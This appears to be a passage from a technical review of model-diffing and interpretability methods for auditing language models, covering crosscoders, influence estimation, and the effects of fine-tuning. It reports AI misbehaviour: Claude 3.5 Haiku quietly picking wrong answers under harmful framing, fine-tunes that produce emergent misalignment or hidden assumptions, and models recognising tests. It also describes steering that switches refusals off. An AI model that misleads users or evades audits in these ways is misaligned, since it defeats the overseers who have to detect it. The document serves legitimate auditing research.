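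The feature affects censorship in Qwen, but its name may overstate what it represents. The automatic description, based on the texts that activate the feature most, is about Chinese human rights issues, dissent and persecution. A feature that only recognised this topic could produce the same results if Qwen had learned to respond to the topic with refusals and official language, because subtracting the feature would stop the model from treating the question as sensitive. When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the model on controversies in other countries, it began to write about the Communist Party. This rules out a general propaganda feature, but the feature could still represent either what its name suggests or only the topic.

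They also found narrower features for Hong Kong's status, Taiwan, and Chinese lending to developing countries. When they added the Hong Kong feature, Qwen answered the question "What's on your mind?" with a declaration of loyalty to the principle of "one country, two systems".

#### American exceptionalism

The feature for American exceptionalism was found only in Llama. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature added at half its highest natural strength, it instead listed fields in which the United States leads.

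Subtracting the feature from Llama had no notable effect, so the evidence is weaker than it was for Qwen. Llama's normal answers were already fairly balanced, so there may have been nothing to remove. The experiment shows that Llama has a direction that can produce this rhetoric, but it gives little reason to think the direction shapes Llama's ordinary answers.

### Copyright refusals in GPT-OSS

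The second comparison paired OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made the latter by distillation, training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model further on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model.

In the OpenAI model, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they subtracted the feature, the model tried to supply song lyrics and passages from novels that it would normally refuse. It mostly made them up, so removing the refusal didn't unlock memorised text. When they added the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Another feature made the model say it was ChatGPT.

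The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Earlier work had led the researchers to look for political features, but they hadn't known that the two models differed on copyright.

The researchers also found a CCP alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. Both Chinese models come from the same base model, so this is closer to finding the feature twice in one family than to an independent replication. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the project, nevertheless treats the finding as confirmation that the method consistently finds similar behaviour across models.

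### How reliable the differences are

The researchers trained several crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, varying the share of features reserved for each model. For the 5 per cent version, they also used three random seeds:

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% reserved | DFC, 3% reserved | DFC, 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 runs |
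| Chinese lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 runs |

These counts depend on a loose standard for treating features as the same. In one run, the feature counted as CCP alignment was described as being about authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. The standard crosscoder's version was also easy to miss, because 1,897 other features were more strongly tied to Qwen.

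Sparse dictionaries normally vary somewhat between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same Llama 3 8B activations with different seeds, and only 30 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active, as the crosscoder does, varied more than those that use a sparsity penalty.

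#### The cost of false positives

In the 5 per cent version, 5,129 of Qwen's exclusive features and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had a usable description. These were too many to examine by hand, so the researchers had a Claude model flag descriptions that suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most were about violence, sex, hacking and other subjects that ordinary safety training covers, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model's exclusive set. The two models also refused such requests in similar ways. Only five features, four in Qwen and one in Llama, appear in the main results.

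Jiralerspong and Bricken measured exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used this map to translate a feature's direction, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. A feature whose effect didn't transfer at all got the maximum exclusivity score of 5. The DFC's exclusive features scored higher than the standard crosscoder's, and all the political and copyright features scored 5.

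A score of 5 is weak evidence of a difference in behaviour, because many mundane features also scored 5. A random sample of them included hiking trails and winter weather for Llama, and leap years and a web programming framework for Qwen. Qwen very likely has a representation of winter weather. In one example, a direction that made Llama talk about floating islands made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". It scored 5, most likely because the translation failed.

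The researchers define exclusivity as the absence of a direct linear counterpart in the other model, and they caution that the other model may still have the concept. They recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

A control would help show how many exclusive features to expect from that screen when two models have the same training data. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, accepts a comparison only if it finds at least twice as many specific features as a null comparison does. For language models, the control could be a DFC trained on two copies of the same model that differ only in their random seed.

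A simpler method may find many of the same differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model describe how two models' outputs differ. An improved version of this method performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually found more abstract differences. The main advantage of a crosscoder is therefore that it gives researchers directions for steering a model. Comparing outputs could reveal that one model refuses copyright requests, but it wouldn't supply a direction that turns the refusals off. Comparing outputs also can't detect a difference that doesn't affect any of the sampled replies.

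### Why a comparison can't identify the cause

According to Anthropic's summary, the method doesn't determine where a feature came from. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining text, post-training, tokeniser, architecture and developer, and any of these could contribute.

Qwen's replies on Chinese politics offer some clues about which stage of training shaped them. Qwen refuses the question about 1989 in the voice of an AI assistant, which suggests post-training, because ordinary web pages contain few examples of an assistant declining to discuss Tiananmen. Its answer on Hong Kong repeats official phrases, which it could have picked up from Chinese web pages without anyone intending it. The DeepSeek result points towards pretraining, because the two models share a base, but DeepSeek's additional training text came from another Chinese company's model and could have had the same effect.

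A model's architecture probably doesn't give it political opinions, but it can affect which features look exclusive to one model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models, one dense and one a mixture of experts, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. Their crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 for the dense model only and 910 for the mixture model only. About 18 per cent of the features looked exclusive to one model even though the training text was identical.

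These counts are rough. Low cosine similarity between a feature's two directions is normal for separately trained models, but Chaudhari and colleagues took it as a sign that the crosscoder had wrongly labelled the feature as shared. So they forced some features to have the same direction in both models, which may have pushed others into the exclusive groups. They also didn't examine what the features meant.

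### Changing only the data

To attribute a difference between models to training data, researchers need models that are otherwise the same, and they need to know how much models differ by chance. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. Early in training the predictions quickly became more alike, then they diverged sharply, and later they slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and content words, and auditors are usually more interested in content words.

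In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab extended this approach to data by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model and variants that differed only in the seed, the order of the training text or the subset of it used. The variants' output distributions differed but became more similar during training. This is some evidence that models trained on different parts of a large general text collection behave similarly. But two subsets of one collection probably have much the same mix of topics and viewpoints, unlike the collections of an American and a Chinese developer. The study also measured only outputs, so the variants could still differ internally.

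*Double Trouble* (2026) examines 40 matched models whose data differ more. Each has 310 million parameters, and some were trained only on English, others on English plus one of eight languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. The study measures where English concepts fall along contrasts between pairs of words, such as "red" and "white". The researchers first aligned the models' English word vectors, then tested concepts held out from that step. English-only models with different seeds served as the baseline. Relative to this baseline, adding a second language changed how English concepts relate to each other.

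This is the clearest evidence here that training data affects a model's internal organisation, because the design accounts for both architecture and chance. It also suggests that Qwen and Llama could represent the same English word differently partly because of the other languages in their training text. But it doesn't show whether such differences change a model's output.

The steps a model uses for a task seem to depend less on its training text. *The Same But Different* (2024) compares GPT-2 Small, trained on English, with a Chinese model with the same architecture. The two models had no training text in common, but they used largely similar circuits to work out who receives something in a sentence with two names. Attention heads that lower the score of a name appeared only in the English model, and heads that suppress copying appeared only in the Chinese one. With only one model per language,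 we can't tell whether these differences come from the language or the random seed.

The Goldfish collection has separately trained models for 350 languages, all with the same architecture. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, proposed training a sparse autoencoder on each model and matching features by how they respond to translations of the same sentences. They also planned to check whether related languages share more features. They expected features for punctuation and numerals to appear in every model, but the proposal reports no results.

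### Tracing behaviour back to training text

Controlled experiments show what kinds of data can change a model, but not which documents led to a particular reply. Researchers need the training text to identify those documents. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods that search for text matching the reply from methods that estimate how much a document influenced it.

#### Matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the public training text of the institute's OLMo models. For each position in a model's reply, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs word for word in the training text. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps the most distinctive of the rest and displays documents that contain them. A sorted index of the training text lets it search trillions of tokens in seconds.

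If Qwen's training text were public, someone could search it for the wording of the refusal about 1989. If the wording appeared only in the post-training examples, that would strongly suggest a deliberate choice or copying from another assistant. Finding it nowhere would be less informative, because a model can learn to refuse from examples with different wording. A match wouldn't prove cause either, because a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without any particular one of them.

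#### Estimating influence

Influence methods ask how the model would change if a document had more or less weight in training. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss, and let $m$ be any number computed from the model, such as the probability of a refusal. If one adds a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to document $z$ and trains to the minimum again, then

$$\frac{dm}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(z).$$

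Here $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the document, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient determines the direction in which training on the document moves the weights, and $H^{-1}$ accounts for how sharply the loss on the other documents rises when the weights move.

Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and is fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ for each. The best weight is their average, 3, and $H$ is 1. Setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/3$ removes the 6 from the average loss. The gradient on the 6 is $3-6=-3$, so the formula estimates that the weight will change by $-\tfrac13\times 3=-1$. The true change is −1.5, since the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate is poor because the 6 is a third of the data. With a thousand numbers, the error would be about 0.1 per cent of the true change.

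In a language model, by contrast, one document is a tiny share of the training data, but $H$ is enormous. For 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that the loss has reached a minimum, but training usually stops before then.

TracIn, another method covered by Barez and colleagues, avoids $H$ by following the course of training. One training step on document $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on a test text $z'$ by $\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z')$. Adding this up over saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, gives

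$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_t(z)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_t(z').$$

A large positive score means that training on $z$ helped the model predict $z'$. A third approach trains many models on random subsets of the data, then learns to predict a model's output based on which documents were in its subset. This comes closest to a real experiment but requires far too much computation for a large model, so methods such as TRAK approximate it.

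These methods could in principle explain a feature, not only a reply. If $m$ is the activation of the CCP alignment feature on a question about Tiananmen, the first formula ranks documents by how much they strengthened that activation. The ranking could be checked by retraining a small model without the top-ranked documents and seeing whether the feature weakens.

### Watching a feature form

Researchers can also use checkpoints to find when something appears during training, by running the same probe or measurement on each one and looking for the point where it begins to work. The Pythia models are particularly useful for this because their developers released 154 checkpoints per model, along with the training text. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses these checkpoints to follow attention heads that seem to help with ambiguous words. For the smallest Pythia model, it covers all nine released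 seeds, for a total of 1,386 checkpoints.

Repeating the measurement across seeds, as Trott did for previous-token heads, shows whether a change is a regular stage of training or an accident of one run. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of a small model, based on estimates of how sensitive each attention head is to particular tokens, but its main analysis covers only one seed in detail.

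Checkpoints could help show whether Qwen's CCP alignment feature came from pretraining or post-training. If the feature already worked in the last checkpoint before post-training, the pretraining text would be enough to explain its existence, though post-training might still have connected it to refusals. Timing alone can't identify the responsible documents, because a model trains on many documents between two checkpoints. A stronger test would be to restart training twice from an earlier checkpoint, once with the suspected documents and once without.

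### What closed models withhold

Text matching requires the training data, influence estimates require the data and the weights, and developmental studies require checkpoints. The developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 Astra provide none of these to the public. Companies have reasons to keep training data secret, since it is commercially valuable and can contain copyrighted or private material. A public summary of sources, like OpenAI's, may confirm that a model was trained on web pages, but nobody can use it to check whether the training data included a particular sentence.

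Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI released the weights of Llama, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b without their full training text, so outsiders can steer the features described above but can't trace them to training documents. Models that allow both, such as Pythia and OLMo, are generally smaller and less capable than the ones people most want to understand.

Developers can use all of these methods on their own models. Anthropic has used model diffing to trace how Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned during training to recognise when it was being tested.

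### The text used to find features

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders have their own training text, separate from the language model's. This text limits which features they can find, because a feature that is never active in it contributes nothing to the activations they learn to reconstruct.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues showed this with refusals in a small Qwen chat model in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They trained two autoencoders on the same layer, each with 32,768 features and on 400 million tokens. One used a general dataset of mostly web text, and the other used chatbot conversations. Their target was the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests.

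A single feature from the autoencoder trained on conversations matched the refusal direction better than a combination of 32 features from the autoencoder trained on general text. Removing that single feature from the model's activations stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction. The closest feature in the general-text autoencoder was broader and responded to words such as "bomb" in any context. Harmful requests are rare in web text, so a dedicated feature for them is of little use to an autoencoder trained on it.

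The usual quality scores barely reflected this. On conversations, the general-text autoencoder explained 75 per cent of the variance, compared with 81 per cent for the one trained on conversations. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations from conversations captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from general text. The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters and one autoencoder per condition, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

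A sparse autoencoder can need much less text to reconstruct a model's activations well than to learn a stable set of features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. The autoencoders trained on less data often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the references. But in one set for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent at 50 million.

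Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of tokens with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. Random samples gave better reconstruction, but varied samples gave features that were easier to describe in 79 per cent of comparisons. An auditor looking for rare behaviour might reasonably accept worse reconstruction to get clearer features.

The Llama and Qwen crosscoder was trained on web pages and chatbot conversations, which included plenty of political text and many requests to an assistant. If one of the models behaved differently only during long programming tasks with access to a company's files, its exclusive features would probably not include that difference, and an auditor who searched all 6,554 of them would miss it. To catch it, the auditor would have to include such tasks in the crosscoder's training text, which requires some idea of where the difference might appear.

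## What safety tuning and fine-tuning change inside a model

Comparing a model with its own earlier version is easier than comparing Llama with Qwen, because post-training starts from the base model's weights. The post-trained model inherits the base model's tokeniser, layers and coordinates, so it starts with the same feature directions, unlike a model trained from a different seed. How far those directions then move depends on the examples and rewards used in post-training.

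Much of the research on probes, dictionaries and neurons uses base models, while the public uses tuned assistants, so it matters how much tuning changes a model's internals. If safety tuning mostly changes when a model uses mechanisms it already had, much of that research carries over. If it builds new mechanisms, researchers have to start again after each round of training.

### Which tools survive post-training

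Suppose a researcher fits a probe to a base model, with score $w\cdot h+b$ and a threshold at zero, and post-training then adds the same vector $\delta$ to the activations on every text. The score becomes

$$w\cdot(h+\delta)+b = (w\cdot h+b) + w\cdot\delta.$$

If texts about European countries used to score about 2 and other texts about −2, and $w\cdot\delta$ is 3, the two groups now score about 5 and 1. The probe now classifies every text as being about a European country. It still scores the European texts higher, so a few labelled examples are enough to set a new threshold. If the direction has turned, moving the threshold may not help, and the researcher has to refit the probe.

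Developers are increasingly interested in monitors that read a model's activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team is working on such monitors, partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Training can make internal monitors less reliable, so one that works well on one version of a model may not work as well on the next.

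A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model can describe the post-trained model only with features it learned from the base model. Anything post-training added ends up in the reconstruction error or gets spread over features that mean something else. The base model's SAE can still be informative, as Kissane and colleagues found with refusals in a small Qwen model.

Some researchers deliberately reuse sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained before fine-tuning to measure what fine-tuning changed. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* trained SAEs on two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful examples such as bad medical advice. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to misbehave on subjects far from its training examples. They averaged the difference between activations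 before and after fine-tuning over a shared set of prompts, then looked for the SAE features that best matched this average difference. The features that had become stronger included ones for villain personas and gaslighting.

OpenAI had used a similar approach before. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes its first step as selecting the SAE features whose activations changed most after a problematic fine-tune. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), that line of work showed that directions controlling emergent misalignment already exist in the model before fine-tuning, but only become reliably active afterwards.

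Neurons show a similar pattern. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. The fine-tuned models had backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger), emergent misalignment or preferences picked up indirectly. A description of a neuron in the base model is therefore a reasonable first guess for the fine-tuned one, although the neuron can keep its function and still start firing in new situations.

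*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* attributes safety behaviour to about 5 per cent of neurons, based on experiments that patched only those neurons' activations. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, that would still be about 23,000 neurons.

Fine-tuning may create new features as well as reuse existing ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, acquired a general feature for harmful requests during fine-tuning. It seems to combine features for specific kinds of harm that the model had learned in pretraining. A dictionary made for the base model would contain those specific features but lack the general one, which a safety researcher would most want to monitor.

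### Learning when to use a skill

The most detailed test of reuse concerns reasoning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked what a "thinking" model, trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, has learned that its base model lacks. They tried to rebuild the thinking model from the base model and a handful of steering vectors:

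1. They averaged the thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained a tiny SAE on the averages. The selected dictionaries had only 5 to 15 features, so each had to stand for a broad kind of step, such as checking a result or backtracking.
2. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector in the base model. They used the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens, and adjusted the vector to make the base model predict the thinking model's token.
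3. They let the base model write. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the SAE read the thinking model's state, picked a kind of step, and the software added the matching vector to the base model.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that this hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{thinking}-\text{base}}.$$

If the base model solved 40 per cent of problems, the thinking model 80 and the hybrid 70, the hybrid would recover 75 per cent of the gap between the other two. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the results over three sets of maths problems.

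| How the thinking model was trained | Model pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4 | About 76% on average |
| Distillation from a stronger model's reasoning | 4 | About 11% on average, from nothing in the two smallest to 15–20% in the two largest |
| Reasoning demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 1 | About 20% |

In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that its base model can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. The tiny dictionaries were also unusually stable. When the team retrained one with five seeds, 93 per cent of the features matched, compared with the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose reported for a large dictionary.

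The 76 per cent result is good evidence that the base model can carry out the steps, but it doesn't show that deciding when to take them is simple, because the thinking model runs alongside the base model throughout. A choice among 15 vectors carries less than four bits of information, which is too little to dictate the text. But the thinking model's interventions also mark each point at which the base model is about to write something different from what the thinking model would write, and knowing where a solution is going wrong is a large part of being good at maths.

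The low figure for distilled models shows that these vectors don't capture the difference, but new mechanisms are only one possible reason. A distilled model also picks up its teacher's phrasing, which a dozen vectors may fail to reproduce even if the underlying reasoning steps are the same. Still, the gap between the two training methods also appeared in pairs of the same size, at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. It is therefore useful to know how a thinking model was trained before applying base-model tools to it, and researchers can expect more trouble if it was distilled.

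### How Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds an answer

Safety tuning can change what a model does with information it already has. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, traced one case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly when asked plainly. When they put a sentence in front of each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, or 62 questions. The model chose wrong answers rather than refusing. The base model still scored 100 per cent.

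A score of 48.1 per cent on two-choice questions is about what random guessing would produce. A model that always gave the wrong answer would score close to zero, so this score alone is not evidence of a consistent strategy of misleading the user. It is consistent with a mechanism that randomizes the choice, or one that reverses the answer on about half of the questions.

Goel and colleagues tested three explanations, one of which was that the harmful framing changes which answer the model treats as true. They checked this using a feature that normally activates on the correct answer. The feature was weaker under the harmful framing, but in 93 per cent of cases it still activated more strongly on the correct answer than on the wrong one.

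Another possibility was that the model selects the correct answer as usual and a later step flips it. If so, the attention heads that normally pick out the right option would still attend to it. They often didn't, which rules out a late flip and suggests that something interferes with the attention itself.

#### Two signals in one attention score

The explanation that held up involves an interaction between features inside those heads. If the query and the key are each approximately a sum of feature directions, the attention score splits into one term for every pair of features:

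$$q\cdot k \approx \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\,\beta_j\,(q_i\cdot k_j),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the query side and $\beta_j$ the strength of feature $j$ on the key side. Normally, a feature meaning roughly "a multiple-choice answer is needed" on the query side combines with "correct answer" on the key side to raise the score. Under the harmful framing, a second pair matters too. On the query side is a feature that elsewhere activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect". On the key side are features that detect harm. This pair lowers the score.

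To see how the two can compete, suppose that the helpful pair contributes $3c$ and the harmful pair $-2rh$, where $c$ is the strength of "correct answer", $h$ of harm detection and $r$ of "refuse and redirect". Let the correct option have $c=1$ and $h=1.5$, and the wrong one $c=0.2$ and $h=0$. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Condition | Score, correct option | Score, wrong option |
|---|---|---|
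| No refusal feature ($r=0$) | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Refusal feature active ($r=1$) | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Refusal feature active, harm on the wrong option raised to 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

With the refusal feature active, the head attends more to the wrong option, although "correct answer" is as strong as before. Goel and colleagues tried two ways to undo this. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 per cent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which makes it less likely that the steering simply made the model generally more compliant. Making the wrong answer look more harmful, as in the table's last row, raised accuracy to 81 per cent.

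The interaction between harm detection and "refuse and redirect" was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in a typical answer-selecting head. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no direct interaction with "correct answer", so the model doesn't seem to suppress the answer for being correct.

In the toy example, lowering harm detection on the correct option would also work, but in Haiku it didn't work consistently. The researchers suggest that the model spreads its assessment of harm over several features and layers, so suppressing one leaves the rest in place. Part of the interaction also comes from error terms that the feature dictionary doesn't capture, so the researchers' account explains the main pathway but not the whole mechanism.

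The mechanism may apply beyond quizzes. The same refusal feature interacts similarly with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, when the model usually avoids a diagnosis and recommends a doctor. The team found a similar pattern when a user wanted help with a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. They present all these results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting, and don't know whether post-training built the mechanism or only connected one that the base model already had.

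The study gives unusually direct evidence that a withheld answer can still be present inside a model. The researchers could record the model's internal state, decode the correct answer from it in most cases, and restore that answer with a targeted change. The model's replies alone would have suggested that it was guessing at random. Relying only on the "correct answer" feature would also have misled an auditor on about nine of the 129 questions, where it pointed to the wrong option.

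### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Goel and colleagues knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. An auditor often doesn't, and has to start from two versions of a model and ask what the training between them did. Minder and colleagues found a surprisingly easy way to do this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, took the middle layer, and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions:

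$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j,n}-h^{\text{base}}_{j,n}\right).$$

Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks random differences by a factor of about 100 and leaves the shift that fine-tuning causes regardless of topic, like the vector $\delta$ that broke the probe above. If fine-tuning had only affected how the model handles the subject it was fine-tuned on, averaging over random web pages would leave little difference.

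The team decoded this average with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt to repeat a token and records what the model outputs. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the average to the activations at every position, scaling it up as much as they could while keeping the text coherent.

They tried this on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately given unusual training. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, and six played a game in which they hint at a secret word without saying it. The last had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. In Patchscope's output for this model, "cat" ranked second, after a line break, and "tiger" and "kitty" ranked a little lower. When the team steered the model and asked for a joke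 about a barista, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

To measure how useful these traces are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 that had to work out the purpose of the training. Other agents could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models. The agent with the traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Its answers were sometimes incomplete. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, it described training in technical recipe writing, which is the right subject, but missed that the facts were false. That answer scored 3 out of 5.

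#### Why ordinary post-training may be harder to read

The traces may reflect how researchers build these models more than fine-tuning in general. If every training document is about baking, a constant shift towards baking makes all of them easier to predict, and there are no other documents that it would make harder to predict. The model can then learn the shift as a shortcut. Minder and colleagues suspect this kind of overfitting, and their tests support it. Removing the shift made the model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

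Ordinary chat training covers thousands of subjects, so a constant bias towards any one of them would usually raise the loss. A method that works well on narrow model organisms could therefore find very little in a commercial assistant. This is a problem for much of the evidence on auditing, because model organisms are often the only models for which researchers know what an audit should find.

### Crosscoders for a small change

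An average difference gives one vector per position, even if training changed several things. A crosscoder, the shared dictionary used to compare Llama and Qwen, could in principle separate those changes. However, when a crosscoder compares a model with its own fine-tune, its method of enforcing sparsity can produce false differences or hide real ones.

Early crosscoders penalised active features in proportion to the length of their directions. Take a feature that both models have, with activation 1 and a true length of $t$ in one of them. If training picks the length $d$ that minimises

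$$(t-d)^2+\lambda d,$$

the result is $d=t-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a feature of length 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model comes out with lengths 1.5 and 0. It looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too. Researchers call this shrinkage.

The same penalty can also split a shared concept in two. One feature with directions in both models incurs the same penalty as two features that fire on the same texts, one for each model, so training does not favor the shared version. This splitting, called latent decoupling, adds two false "differences" to the list. Kassem and colleagues cite both problems as their reason for fixing the number of active features instead. Under that rule, a split concept takes up two of the available places when one would be enough.

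But a crosscoder has a fixed number of places, and training fills them with the features that most help reconstruction. If fine-tuning shifts a vector of length 50 by a vector of length 2, the shift accounts for only $4/2500$, or 0.16 per cent, of the squared length, so a crosscoder that ignores it reconstructs the vector almost as well. According to Kassem and colleagues, standard crosscoders consistently miss the important features of narrow fine-tunes for this reason. These crosscoders include the version with reserved features that Jiralerspong, who also worked on this study, had developed for comparing unrelated models.

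#### Delta-Crosscoder

Their Delta-Crosscoder makes the difference itself something the dictionary has to explain. With $\Delta=x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}}$, training adds the term

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\lVert \Delta-\sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}}-d_i^{\text{base}})\Big\rVert^2.$$

When both vectors come from the same text, most of what the models share cancels in $\Delta$, so the shift of length 2 is no longer negligible. The sum covers only the set $N$ of non-shared features, which makes up 80 per cent of the dictionary but is allowed fewer active features. Shared features still help reconstruct the activations, but not the difference between them.

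The training text also helps reveal what fine-tuning changed. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then used the resulting texts as part of the input. The fine-tuned model's answers can show faint traces of the fine-tuning even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, of the same four types that Minder and colleagues had used. For each one, they steered with the three non-shared features tied most strongly to one model. In every organism, they found features that could produce or reduce the trained behaviour, while earlier crosscoders yielded none with a comparable effect. One feature in a misaligned model, for instance, activated on role play, manipulation and risky cryptocurrency advice.

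Delta-Crosscoder only matched the simple averaging method, but it produces separate features and doesn't need an agent to investigate the model. Its default training text included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have, though leaving that data out made no qualitative difference. Because the model organisms were all narrow fine-tunes, the doubt about constant shifts also applies here.

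### Comparing outputs alone

Kempf and colleagues compared two methods for finding differences between two models from their replies. One used a language model to read the replies, and the other used an SAE inside a separate "reader" model that processed them. The language-model method did about as well as the SAE-based one. Neither had access to the internals of the two models being compared, so the study can't show that reading replies is as informative as examining activations.

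Its three test cases illustrate what outputs can reveal. All used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and the researchers checked the resulting descriptions on 500 others.

The first model was a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The description was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4 per cent), so a smaller sample could have missed it. The language-model method also found that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

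The researchers also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. Both methods found undocumented changes in style, and a manual check confirmed them. Tables appeared in 13.9 per cent of the preview version's replies, up from 0.7 per cent in the stable version. When a commercial model is available only through an interface, this may be the only kind of comparison an outsider can make.

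Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume silently that the user is a woman. They detected real side effects of the training, namely shorter replies and occasional glitches, but not the assumption itself. When the researchers rechecked the data, they found that the model had never stated the assumption. They accept that any output-only method would have missed it, and that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Output-only methods would have the same limitation with a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

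#### An audit with three sets of tools

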